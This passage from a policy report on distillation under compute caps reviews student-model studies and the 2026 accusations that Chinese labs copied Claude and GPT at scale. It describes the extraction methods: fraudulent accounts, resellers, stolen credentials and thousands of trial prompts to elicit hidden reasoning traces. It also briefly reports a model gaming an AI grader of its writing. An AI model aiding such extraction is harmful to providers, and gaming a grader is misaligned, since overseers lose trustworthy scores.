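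Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets its abilities mainly from pre-training, and that a modest amount of later training only helps it use them. They thought a model trained to imitate ChatGPT would need a dataset approaching the size of those used in pre-training to match it broadly, and they weren't sure that was feasible.

The last row of the table narrows that conclusion, because imitation did work in 2023 when the training text resembled the test. With only 6,000 such examples, the 13-billion-parameter student closed about two thirds of its gap to ChatGPT. Training on everyday conversation did not produce the broad improvement that people had hoped for.

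### The students of DeepSeek-R1

With reasoning models, a teacher's text came to include the working the model writes before it answers. This *reasoning trace* often runs to thousands of tokens and includes wrong turns, checks and corrections. Several developers have let users see it.

Training on a teacher's full traces, rather than on its final answers alone, makes a large difference to the student. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) compares the two methods using a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, which solved 74.9% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems after training on full traces and 6.1% after training on final answers. Part of that difference probably arises because a model trained on bare answers stops writing out its own working.

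*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes the best-known students of this kind. DeepSeek had an intermediate version of R1 write several solutions to each problem and kept only the correct ones, which gave about 600,000 examples, nearly all in mathematics and programming. It added about 200,000 examples of other tasks, such as writing, factual questions and translation, many of them from the training data of its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3. It then trained six open-weight models from the Qwen and Llama families on the combined set, without reinforcement learning.

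The table shows the percentage of problems that five of the students solved in DeepSeek's own tests. It also includes the most important control, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without a teacher.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, Qwen 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| Student, Qwen 7 billion | 55.5 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
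| Student, Qwen 14 billion | 69.7 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| Student, Qwen 32 billion | 72.6 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| Student, Llama 70 billion | 70.0 | 65.2 | 57.5 |
| Control, Qwen 32 billion with reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Teacher, DeepSeek-R1 | 79.8 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

The student and the control both started from Qwen2.5-32B, so the 26-point difference on AIME comes from the training. The control's lower score doesn't seem to be due to too little training. It trained for more than 10,000 steps with 512 solutions in each, or over five million solutions, all of which it generated itself. The student saw about 800,000 examples two or three times each.

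Smaller models show a similar difference. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out before the first reasoning model and so can't have been pre-trained on reasoning traces. It reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 55.5% for the student of the same size, though that student started from a newer Qwen model. DeepSeek had earlier tried reinforcement learning on two other small models, but their AIME scores didn't meaningfully improve because the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. A teacher's traces therefore seem to give small models reasoning habits that they rarely develop through reinforcement learning alone.

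### A thousand examples

DeepSeek used 800,000 examples, but a student can do surprisingly well with far fewer. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which could already follow instructions, on just 1,000. The teacher was Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, and Google's paid API returned its reasoning traces along with its answers at the time.

The researchers first collected traces for 59,000 questions. They removed badly formatted examples and any question that the student or a smaller Qwen model could already answer, then chose 1,000 of the rest across 50 subjects, favouring questions with long traces. Training on these 1,000 examples raised the student's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%, and on GPQA Diamond from 49.0% to 56.6%. The teacher scored 60.0% on AIME.

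A control student trained on all 59,000 examples scored 53.3% on AIME, solving one more of the 30 problems than the original student. Another control, trained on 1,000 examples picked at random, scored 36.7%. The choice of examples therefore mattered more than their number, at least for a model of this size.

Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that Qwen2.5 had already learned to reason in pre-training and that the examples only activate this ability. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) reports that LIMO's developers give the same explanation for their model, a similar student trained on 817 examples. The s1 dataset supports this explanation, because only 53.6% of its solutions were correct and the student is very unlikely to have learned new mathematics from them.

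The teacher still mattered a great deal, as results on a newer test show. AIME 2025 took place after Alibaba had released Qwen2.5, so its problems can't have been in the pre-training data. s1 scored only 26.7% on it. A week after releasing s1, Muennighoff and colleagues replaced Gemini's traces with DeepSeek-R1's for the same 1,000 questions and trained the model again. The new model, s1.1, scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 and 50.0% on AIME 2025. The s1 paper reports that DeepSeek's own 32-billion-parameter student, trained on 800 times as many examples, scored 49.6% on AIME 2025. A difference of one or two problems means little on such short tests, but s1's drop was seven problems.

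The s1 paper also describes budget forcing, a method that inserts the word "Wait" when the model is about to stop thinking. This raised s1's AIME 2024 score from 50.0% to 56.7%, but further use brought no gain. *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that scores rise smoothly with thinking time mainly because the model's thinking is cut short at the lower end. Models with no teacher show the same pattern, so the rise is poor evidence of what a student learned. The gain from 26.7% to 50.0% doesn't depend on budget forcing.

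s1 is a problem for a treaty mainly because its dataset is so small. The 4.7 million tokens come to roughly 20 megabytes of text, which anyone can download. If a thousand examples are enough to bring out a strong base model's reasoning ability, closing access to the teacher once those examples are public achieves little.

### More data for a smaller student

Smaller students seem to need many more examples. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on the choice of training text. In each, they varied one step of the process, produced 31,600 examples and trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them. They then used the best choices to build 1.2 million examples, with traces from Alibaba's reasoning model QwQ-32B, and trained the same model on them to create OpenThinker3-7B.

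The researchers set four tests aside until the experiments were over, so that the choice of data couldn't favour those tests. The table gives the percentages on them.

| Held-out test | Starting model | DeepSeek's 7-billion student | OpenThinker3-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 8.0 | 38.0 | 53.3 |
| HMMT February 2025, a harder mathematics competition | 2.0 | 25.0 | 42.7 |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 | 16.3 | 34.5 | 51.7 |
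| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions | 12.7 | 12.4 | 10.2 |

The gains in mathematics and programming are too large for familiarity with the tests to explain. They also grew with each version of the dataset. Students trained on the first version, with 17,000 examples, scored 12.7% on AIME 2025, and those trained on versions with 114,000, 1 million and 1.2 million examples scored 25.3%, 38.7% and 53.3%. The last version was only slightly larger than the one before it, so most of the final rise must come from better questions and a better teacher.

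OpenThinker3-7B's lead over DeepSeek's student is less certain, because scores depend heavily on how researchers run a test. Guha and colleagues measured 33.2% for DeepSeek's student on GPQA Diamond, while DeepSeek had reported 49.1%. OpenThinker3-7B scored 53.7%, which puts it about 20 points ahead by Guha and colleagues' measurement but less than five ahead by DeepSeek's. Similarly, DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 in DeepSeek's tests but 58.3% in the s1 paper's comparison.

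### What the training took

*DeepSeek-R1* gives enough detail to work out the student training compute. The dataset has 804,745 examples with an average of 5,355 tokens:

$$804{,}745 \times 5{,}355 \approx 4.3 \times 10^{9} \text{ tokens}$$

Each student went through the data two or three times, which makes between 8.6 and 12.9 billion tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter student, the rule of $6ND$ then gives

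$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (8.6 \text{ to } 12.9 \times 10^{9}) \approx 1.7 \text{ to } 2.5 \times 10^{21} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The estimate of $8 \times 10^{20}$ given earlier for the same student is lower because it counts a single pass through the data.

For s1, the dataset has 4.7 million tokens and the student went through it five times:

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (5 \times 4.7 \times 10^{6}) \approx 4.5 \times 10^{18} \text{ FLOP}$$

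The reported training time provides a check on this figure. Muennighoff and colleagues used 16 H100 chips for 26 minutes, or about 7 chip-hours. At the full rated speed of about $10^{15}$ FLOP per second per chip, that would be $2.5 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP. The two figures agree if the chips ran at just under a fifth of their rated speed, which is plausible for such a short run.

The largest imitation run in the 2023 study trained a 13-billion-parameter model on 150 million tokens. This took about $1.2 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, more than twice as much as s1. A lack of compute therefore doesn't explain why the early imitators did badly. The better results came from reasoning traces, a stronger starting model and training text that matched the tests.

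The largest input by far is that starting model. Alibaba pre-trained Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, so the 32-billion-parameter version took

$$6 \times (3.2 \times 10^{10}) \times (1.8 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

Training DeepSeek's student added less than a thousandth to the compute Alibaba had used to pre-train the base model, and training s1 added about a millionth. Neither group could have pre-trained that model itself under a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap. A developer starting from scratch could train a model of that size on at most about 5 trillion tokens, leaving it with a weaker student to teach. Both groups avoided this limit only because Alibaba had published the model's parameters.

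Distillation did let these students skip the teacher's reinforcement learning. DeepSeek reports using 142,000 H800 GPU-hours to turn its base model into R1-Zero, a first version, and then R1. At the chips' full rated speed, that would be about $5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP. The real figure must be well below that, but it is probably still many times what the 32-billion-parameter student needed.

Teacher inference compute is harder to estimate. The earlier figure of about $3 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP counts only the tokens in the finished dataset, not the wrong solutions that DeepSeek threw away. DeepSeek reports using 5,000 chip-hours to create the data. At full rated speed, that would be $1.8 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 60 times as much, but chips don't reach that speed when they generate text. A law that counted teacher inference would have to specify which method to use.

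These costs also give reason to revisit the 2023 doubts about very large imitation datasets. At DeepSeek's rate, a trillion tokens of teacher text would take about 1.2 million chip-hours, or $2.3 million at the $2 an hour that DeepSeek assumes. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on it once would take $1.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, well under the cap. None of the experiments described here came near that scale, so they can't show whether training on that much text would also give a student broad knowledge.

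### What students do not learn

Factual knowledge is the clearest gap in what students gain. On the multiple-choice part of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of specialist questions from many fields, OpenThinker3-7B did no better than the model it started from. The other 7- and 8-billion-parameter reasoning models in the same comparison also failed to beat that model. The scores are so low that guessing could account for them, so the test can't detect small gains, but a large gain would have shown up.

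Science questions that need both knowledge and reasoning fall in between. Measured from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct's scores of 26.7% on AIME 2024 (mathematics) and 49.0% on GPQA Diamond (science), DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student closed 86% of the gap to its teacher in mathematics but only 58% in science. Size also seems to matter more in science. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student beat the 32-billion-parameter Qwen student on GPQA Diamond, though not on AIME. This comparison is only suggestive because the students come from different model families, but it fits the view that a model's parameter count limits how many facts it can hold.

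DeepSeek tested R1 on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, but reported the students' results only in mathematics, science and programming. Those results don't directly measure how much the students learned from the 200,000 general examples.

Training a student on reasoning traces from one subject doesn't always improve it in another. When Guha and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model on 31,600 mathematics traces from QwQ-32B, its average test score rose from about 46% to 72% in mathematics and from about 29% to 53% in science, but fell from about 17% to 11% in programming. Training on programming traces instead raised the programming average to 30% and also improved mathematics. The fall in programming scores after mathematics training resembles the one that Gudibande and colleagues saw on factual questions. It suggests that whoever trains the student has to collect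 the teacher's text in each area they want to improve.

There is much less evidence on long tasks, such as a software project with many steps. Almost all of DeepSeek's examples are a single question and answer, and DeepSeek warns that this may limit longer exchanges. R1 improved only moderately on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, scoring 49.2% against 42.0% for DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek attributes its software engineering results to a shortage of suitable training data. It reports no software engineering scores for the students, and neither s1 nor OpenThoughts tested this kind of work. Students could hardly be expected to learn from R1's traces an ability that R1 barely had, but we can't infer from this what students of later, more capable teachers would gain.

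### Small students and strong teachers

The capacity gap seen when students train on a teacher's probabilities also appears when they train on its written text. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) found that small students often did worse when trained on long reasoning traces or the output of large teachers than when trained on simpler material. The problem was greater for models that had only been pre-trained than for those already trained to follow instructions, and smaller for models that specialised in mathematics. A student apparently needs some knowledge of a subject before it can learn from advanced reasoning about it. The survey of test-time scaling cited above reports that models with up to 3 billion parameters do better with shorter chains of reasoning.

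Strong teachers can be the wrong choice for somewhat larger students as well. Guha and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with DeepSeek-R1 as teachers for their 7-billion-parameter model. R1 outscored QwQ-32B on several tests, by 8 points on GPQA Diamond and 23 on JEEBench, which uses questions from an Indian engineering entrance exam. But QwQ-32B's students scored about 2 to 3 points higher on average than R1's. Students of a third teacher, Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning-plus, scored more than 10 points below both groups. Benchmark scores alone are therefore a poor basis for choosing a teacher.

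Some work looks for the cause in individual solutions. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) proposes a measure of whether a particular student can use a particular solution. Researchers show the student the first part of a correct solution, let it continue several times, and count how often it reaches the right answer. If it rarely does, the solution may be unsuitable for that student. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) builds the training text from the student's own attempts, which it revises and repairs using evidence.

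Such methods could also narrow the capacity gap for written text. They require more work than saving a teacher's answers, because the copier has to run the student on each problem and adapt the text to the student. But the student is small, so this would add little to the total computation.

### Can a student overtake its teacher?

A student that perfectly copied its teacher's typical answers would only match the teacher. To do better, it needs training text that is better than the teacher's usual output. One way to get such text is to have the teacher try each problem many times and keep the correct solutions. DeepSeek-R1 solves 79.8% of the AIME 2024 problems on an average attempt, but it solves 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. A student that learned to produce the successful solutions every time would score about ten points higher than its teacher's average.

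DeepSeek filtered its data this way, and all six of its students still scored below R1. The students were also much smaller than R1, which has 671 billion parameters, so this result doesn't separate the effect of filtering from the effect of size.

Guha and colleagues tested filtering by generating 63,200 solutions to mathematics problems, selecting half of them by various methods and training a student on each selection. Students averaged 41.6% across all subjects when the selection was random and 40.0% when another model had checked the answers. Training on all 63,200, right or wrong, gave 41.9%. So filtering for correct answers brought no gain, at least for a student still well below its teacher. Such a student may learn mainly how to approach a problem, which it can also learn from a solution that ends in a wrong answer, as the results of s1 suggest. Guha and colleagues leave open whether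 students eventually level off below their teachers or pass them, though they report one student that passed its teacher in legal reasoning.

A student could also learn from several teachers, each the best in its own field. DeepSeek did a simple version of this by taking some of its general examples from DeepSeek-V3, but it published no comparison with a single teacher. Guha and colleagues tested candidate teachers one at a time, then used QwQ-32B for all three of their subjects. These studies therefore don't show whether a student of several teachers can beat the best of them.

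The most important possibility for a compute cap is the cycle Ruiloba Portilla describes, in which a model reasons at length and developers retrain it on its best results. DeepSeek did one round of this while developing R1. It took the correct solutions an intermediate model had written after reinforcement learning and trained a fresh copy of the same base model on them, along with the general examples, so student and teacher were the same size. The table shows the percentage of LiveCodeBench problems the model solved at each stage.

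| Stage of development | Medium problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| After training on a few thousand worked examples | 73.3 | 23.2 |
| After reinforcement learning (the teacher) | 81.8 | 30.4 |
| Fresh copy trained on the teacher's correct solutions (the student) | 81.4 | 33.2 |
| After more reinforcement learning (the final R1) | 83.5 | 34.4 |

The student matched its teacher on medium problems and beat it by about three points on hard ones, although such a small difference could be chance. The later stages added 7 points, then 3, then 1 on hard problems. The gains seem to be levelling off, but the stages used different methods and amounts of training, so the figures can't show where repeated rounds of the same kind would stop helping.

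DeepSeek also tried a closer imitation of AlphaGo. The model divided its answers into steps and searched among possible continuations, while a second model estimated which were promising. DeepSeek then retrained both models on the solutions found and repeated the process, but couldn't get steady improvement. Text offers far more possible continuations than a board game, and when DeepSeek limited the search, the model tended to get stuck on mediocre solutions. The second model was also hard to train well enough to guide the search. DeepSeek describes these as early failures that don't prove the approach can't work.

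Reinforcement learning can be seen as the same cycle in very small steps, and it worked far better. R1-Zero wrote 16 solutions to each problem, and training then made the successful ones more likely. Over 10,400 steps, its score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The score jumped after step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum solution length from about 33,000 to 66,000 tokens, so longer thinking did lead to better training. The whole process took 101,000 chip-hours, or less than $4 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP even if the chips ran at their full rated speed. It would therefore fit under a cap of $10^{24}$ FLOP on a single run, unless the cap also counted the base model's pre-training.

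Each round can only use problems that the model solves at least occasionally. On AIME 2024, R1 failed all 64 attempts at three of the 30 problems, so it would have had no correct solutions to those problems to learn from. A model can only improve on such problems by practising on easier ones or making longer attempts. The cycle also needs a reliable way to tell good solutions from bad. DeepSeek found that automatic checks worked well for mathematics and programming, but not for open-ended writing. When R1 was trained on another model's judgement of its writing, its scores rose while its actual performance declined.

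## Reported large-scale copying of commercial models

Researchers published their methods for most of the student models described so far. A company that copies a rival's closed model has reason to keep quiet, so outsiders learn about such copying mostly from the companies that own the teacher models. In 2026, American AI companies and US security agencies accused Chinese developers of collecting far more text from Claude, GPT and other models than the published experiments used. Even on cautious assumptions, the reported amounts are large enough to have helped the accused companies' models. How much they helped is unknown, and none of these companies was limited to anything near $10^{24}$ FLOP of training compute.

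### The accusations

The dispute began after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, when OpenAI accused the company of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models, according to Nathan Lambert's *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (Interconnects). A US House committee later called it "highly likely" that DeepSeek had used unlawful distillation to create R1, a finding Mahmood (2026) quoted in testimony to the committee. In February 2026, OpenAI repeated the accusation in a memo to Congress, and Google reported a single campaign of more than 100,000 requests to Gemini, according to The Decoder's *Google and OpenAI complain about distillation attacks*.

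The policy researcher Helen Toner told the Senate in April that the most detailed of these early reports came from Anthropic, though she noted that Anthropic itself had judged which interactions were distillation (Toner, 2026). In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a request and the model's reply. Anthropic says it traced the accounts through IP addresses, infrastructure and request metadata, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

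In April the White House also alleged "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" in a memo, and the Chinese embassy called the allegation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba of carrying out the largest known attack of this kind against it. In a letter, Anthropic put the total at 28.8 million exchanges in about six weeks, through almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts (Freifeld 2026, *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*).

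On 8 September, the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that these companies have extracted billions of tokens since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge, and that distillation is the core of the companies' strategy, not a supplement to it.

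Anthropic published much larger counts the same month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers seven Chinese companies. The table lists both these and the earlier counts.

| Company | February report | June letter | September report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | not accused | 28.8 million, 22 April to 5 June | 151 million, May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | not accused | 23 million, May to July |
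| DeepSeek | 150,000 | not accused | 12.1 million, 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.AI) | not accused | not accused | 3.4 million, 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | not accused | not accused | 400,000, 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | not accused | accused, no count |
| SenseTime | not accused | not accused | accused, no count |

The 151 million exchanges are Alibaba's alone, and the five September counts total about 190 million. The June and September figures for Alibaba overlap in time, so they can't simply be added together. Some of the smaller campaigns were also busier than their totals suggest, because the counts cover different periods. DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 exchanges a day over two weeks, more than half of Alibaba's daily average of 1.6 million.

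OpenAI made the last of these accusations on 30 September, against Moonshot. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users at the campaign's peak on 24 and 25 July and shut the campaign down on 28 July. OpenAI attributed only a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, and gave no evidence for this. It wasn't sure that the rest was related.

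### How the text got out

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. According to Anthropic and the US agencies, the accused companies got around this mainly through resellers, known as "transfer stations", which run large numbers of accounts under false identities and pass on their customers' requests. Anthropic says some resellers pay with stolen cards or use credentials stolen from legitimate customers. When Anthropic banned one pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another.

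The companies got some of the text indirectly. SenseTime bought records of other people's Claude conversations from data vendors. Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' requests to Claude, returned Claude's answers as their own and kept copies for training. Xiaomi answered its users with its own models but later ran the saved sessions through Claude. According to Anthropic, MiniMax set up a reseller through a shell company, apparently to collect customers' requests to Claude and GPT and the models' answers.

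The accused companies most wanted the models' reasoning traces, which experiments have found to be far more useful for training than answers alone. Anthropic and OpenAI no longer show customers the full trace, but several of the accused companies found ways to make the models write it out. One tried more than 12,000 different requests to find out which would work.

All three American companies treated this as a breach of their terms of service, which Toner describes as a contractual violation. According to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026), the White House similarly accepts small-scale or authorised distillation as a normal part of AI development, but treats large-scale distillation through fraud or evasion as theft. This distinction is of little use for a compute cap, because a student model learns just as much from text its developer was allowed to use.

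### What the accused and their government say

None of the three companies accused in February had commented when TechInformed covered the story in *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Alibaba's denial of a separate allegation about chip supply doesn't address the distillation charge.

In July, Michael Kratsios, the US president's science adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling its new Kimi K3 model from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. The most specific reply came from Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who pointed out that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company must have trained a frontier model in 15 days. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports his reply and criticism from other researchers, who called the accusation "political" and noted that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

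Xian's timeline is slightly too short. Fable 5 first came out on 9 June, according to Anthropic's launch announcement. Anthropic withdrew it a few days later and brought it back on 1 July. Even so, five weeks with a long interruption would have left time for little more than late post-training. Xian's reply also concerns only Fable 5. Most of the Moonshot requests that Anthropic describes went to its Opus models, and earlier Opus versions had been on sale for months.

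China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusations on 27 July, saying they had no evidence or legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It also accused the US of a double standard, saying that "many" American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research, but it named none. After the September advisory, the ministry called distillation a widely used and neutral technique, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026).

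American companies don't all agree with Anthropic and OpenAI. Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026) describes a 24 July letter in which Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft, Dell and Hugging Face urged policymakers not to confuse ordinary model development with unauthorised copying. Even OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman said in July that it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, about ten weeks before OpenAI accused Moonshot.

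### How far to trust the evidence

Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and it argues in its February report that distillation strengthens the case for restricting chip exports to China, a policy it has long supported. These interests don't make its counts wrong, and the September report includes details that would be risky to invent, such as account numbers, dates and methods. But outsiders can't check the underlying logs. OpenAI has published less and told Johnson that it was withholding further information "for security reasons".

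Some evidence of copying doesn't depend on the accusers. Models have characteristic words and phrases, which researchers have compared to work out which models learned from which. Epoch AI says these comparisons seem to show DeepSeek switching from OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's, but it isn't sure how much weight to give them. It has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's data. Some Chinese models also identify themselves as Claude. Lambert attributes this to training directly on Claude's text, though this behavior can't show how much of that text a company used.

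The joint advisory has the most obvious problems. The agencies list twelve American models that DeepSeek supposedly distilled "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. Most of the twelve didn't exist when R1 first came out in January 2025; only some of the GPT-4 family did. The list also leaves out OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, which was already available and would have been the obvious teacher for R1.

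Later versions explain part of this. DeepSeek released an updated R1 in May 2025, V3.1 in August and V3.2 in December. The updated R1 came late enough to have learned from Claude 3.7, and V3.2 late enough to have learned from all twelve listed models. But Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, after the period the agencies give, so the dates or the list must be wrong. Either way, the list is poor evidence about the original R1, whose low cost drew so much attention.

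The advisory's claims about Moonshot are also uneven. The agencies say Moonshot extracted "significant" Fable 5 data to train Kimi K3, but Anthropic's report offers little support for this. Anthropic says only one of its distillation cases involved Fable or the related Mythos models, and the only attempt on Fable it describes was by Zhipu, which gave up. The agencies' list of Moonshot's teachers also includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model that OpenAI lets anyone download and use.

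The agencies' criticism of DeepSeek's published training cost is better supported than their other claims. They call the $5.6 million figure misleading because it leaves out the cost of the data obtained by distillation. If DeepSeek did use such data, the figure has the same gap as a cap on single training runs, which also leaves out the resources used to produce the data.

### From exchanges to tokens

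The number of exchanges says little about how much a student could learn from them. A better measure is the amount of text, which nobody has published for any single campaign. Lambert suggests assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. For the 13 million exchanges that Anthropic attributed to MiniMax, that gives

$$(1.3 \times 10^{7}) \times (1 \text{ to } 2.5 \times 10^{4}) = 1.3 \text{ to } 3.25 \times 10^{11} \text{ tokens},$$

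or 130 to 325 billion. The table compares this with the training sets of known models, and applies the same assumption to Alibaba.

| Text | Tokens |
|---|---|
| Training set for s1 | 4.7 million |
| Training set for DeepSeek's R1 students | 4.3 billion |
| Post-training examples for Olmo 3, an open American model | 20 billion |
| MiniMax's reported exchanges with Claude | 130 to 325 billion |
| Alibaba's reported exchanges with Claude, May to July | 1.5 to 3.8 trillion |
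| Pre-training text for Qwen2.5 | 18 trillion |

On this assumption, MiniMax collected at least 30 times as much text as DeepSeek used for its student models. Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, thinks it would be very reasonable to make that model's 20-billion-token set ten times larger, so the amount MiniMax collected could meaningfully improve a model's post-training.

The assumption is probably generous. Many of the exchanges were programming sessions in which a model works through a long series of steps, and software often resends the whole conversation with each step. Much of the text is therefore repeated, and only Claude's replies are new. The US agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also suggests closer to thousands of tokens per exchange than tens of thousands. At 1,000 tokens each, MiniMax would have collected 13 billion tokens, still three times the size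 of DeepSeek's training set.

Alibaba's figure is more striking because it approaches the dataset size that Gudibande and colleagues doubted anyone could collect. If the higher estimates are right and Alibaba kept most of the text, it collected about a twelfth to a fifth as much text as it had used to pre-train Qwen2.5. Training a 32-billion-parameter student on all of it once would take about $3$ to $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which is under a cap of $10^{24}$. The same calculation for MiniMax's text gives about $2.5$ to $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP.

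But some of these exchanges were not meant to produce text for a student model to imitate. Anthropic says that Alibaba also used Claude to help build its training software and its environments for reinforcement learning. Zhipu used most of its exchanges in one ten-day period to clean up text it had already collected. Moonshot's total includes answers it passed on to customers, and Anthropic can say only that Moonshot saved at least some of them.

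A small number of prompts can still yield enough data to train a model. The campaign OpenAI observed peaked at 16,000 prompts, far fewer than Alibaba's millions, but s1 needed only 1,000 well-chosen examples, so 16,000 reasoning traces would be plenty for a similar training set.

### The case that distillation explains little

Lambert, the best known of the sceptics, judged in February that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have a negligible effect on its next model. He thought the Moonshot and MiniMax campaigns were big enough to help, but still didn't consider distillation crucial to the Chinese companies' abilities in post-training.

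His main reason is that the best models now get much of their ability from reinforcement learning. Most of the computation in that stage goes into generating attempts at problems, which the model being trained has to do itself. A teacher's text can prepare a student for this stage but can't replace it. Lambert's later piece, *How distillation is used today*, argues that distillation is becoming less important as reinforcement learning takes up a larger share of training. He expects a teacher to help most when a developer moves into a field new to its models, such as research-level physics. He also points out that the strongest model often isn't the best teacher, as Guha and colleagues found for small students.

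Beren Millidge, a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), arguing that Chinese companies copy from models mainly because it is cheaper. Millidge agrees that a teacher's reasoning traces are an efficient way to get reinforcement learning started, but says developers have other ways. They can have a model attempt each problem many times, train it on the correct answers and repeat, which takes more compute. Or they can pay human experts to write out their reasoning, as American companies already do on a large scale. Millidge also says companies have to do the hard parts themselves, such as building good practice problems and reliable ways to check answers.

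If that is right, cutting off access would slow the Chinese companies only briefly. The investor Kevin Xu, writing in Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill*, expects a temporary setback that would hurt independent companies more than large ones such as Xiaomi and ByteDance, which have plenty of their own data.

DeepSeek's published results support the sceptics for large models but not for small ones. Its largest model learned to reason well through reinforcement learning alone, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gained much more from R1's reasoning traces than from reinforcement learning. Moonshot, Alibaba and others compete with American companies mostly with large models, so the result from DeepSeek's largest model is better evidence about them. That evidence is imperfect because reasoning traces had begun to spread across the web, and Millidge doubts that any company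 can now remove them all from its pre-training text.

These sceptics wrote before Anthropic published its September counts, in which DeepSeek's reported total had grown 80-fold. Lambert's view that DeepSeek's use of Claude was negligible may therefore be out of date. The argument about reinforcement learning still holds, because it doesn't depend on how much text a company collects.

It assumes that a teacher model is used only to write text for the student to imitate. In February, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had also used Claude to grade answers during reinforcement learning, and that copiers use Claude to produce tens of thousands of practice problems. In September it reported that Zhipu and Xiaomi had also used Claude as a judge. Lambert replied to the February report that the numbers were very small and that models are unreliable graders. But Millidge considers good problems and reliable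 grading difficult to produce. A strong model that supplies them could speed up reinforcement learning even if the student never copies its answers.

### The case that it explains a lot

Anthropic argues that the rapid progress of the accused companies depends "in significant part" on abilities taken from American models. In its September report, it says its own experiments produced significant gains in reasoning, programming and the use of software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns had collected. It says the gains also spread to subjects that the training text barely covered, including biology and hacking. These results would be important evidence if Anthropic had published the details, but the report gives no scores, model sizes or controls. Published results are more mixed. When Guha and colleagues trained a small student on mathematics traces, it got better at science but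 worse at programming.

People who think distillation matters a great deal disagree about whether its gains last. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that each distilled generation gives China lasting gains. Kratsios suggested in April that models built on distillation may not hold up as American companies get better at blocking it, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). CNAS is surely right about existing models, since a student keeps what it has learned after its developer loses access to the teacher. Kratsios's argument applies only to the developer's chance of keeping up with later models.

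Epoch AI guesses that the saving is several-fold, which falls between the two camps, but its evidence supports only a rough figure. The scores of DeepSeek's student models imply a several-fold saving in pre-training compute on a science test but more than a hundredfold on a mathematics test. Epoch AI suspects that such figures depend too much on the choice of test. Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several tests with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so distillation accounts for at most a sixfold saving there.

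### Comparing the two countries' models

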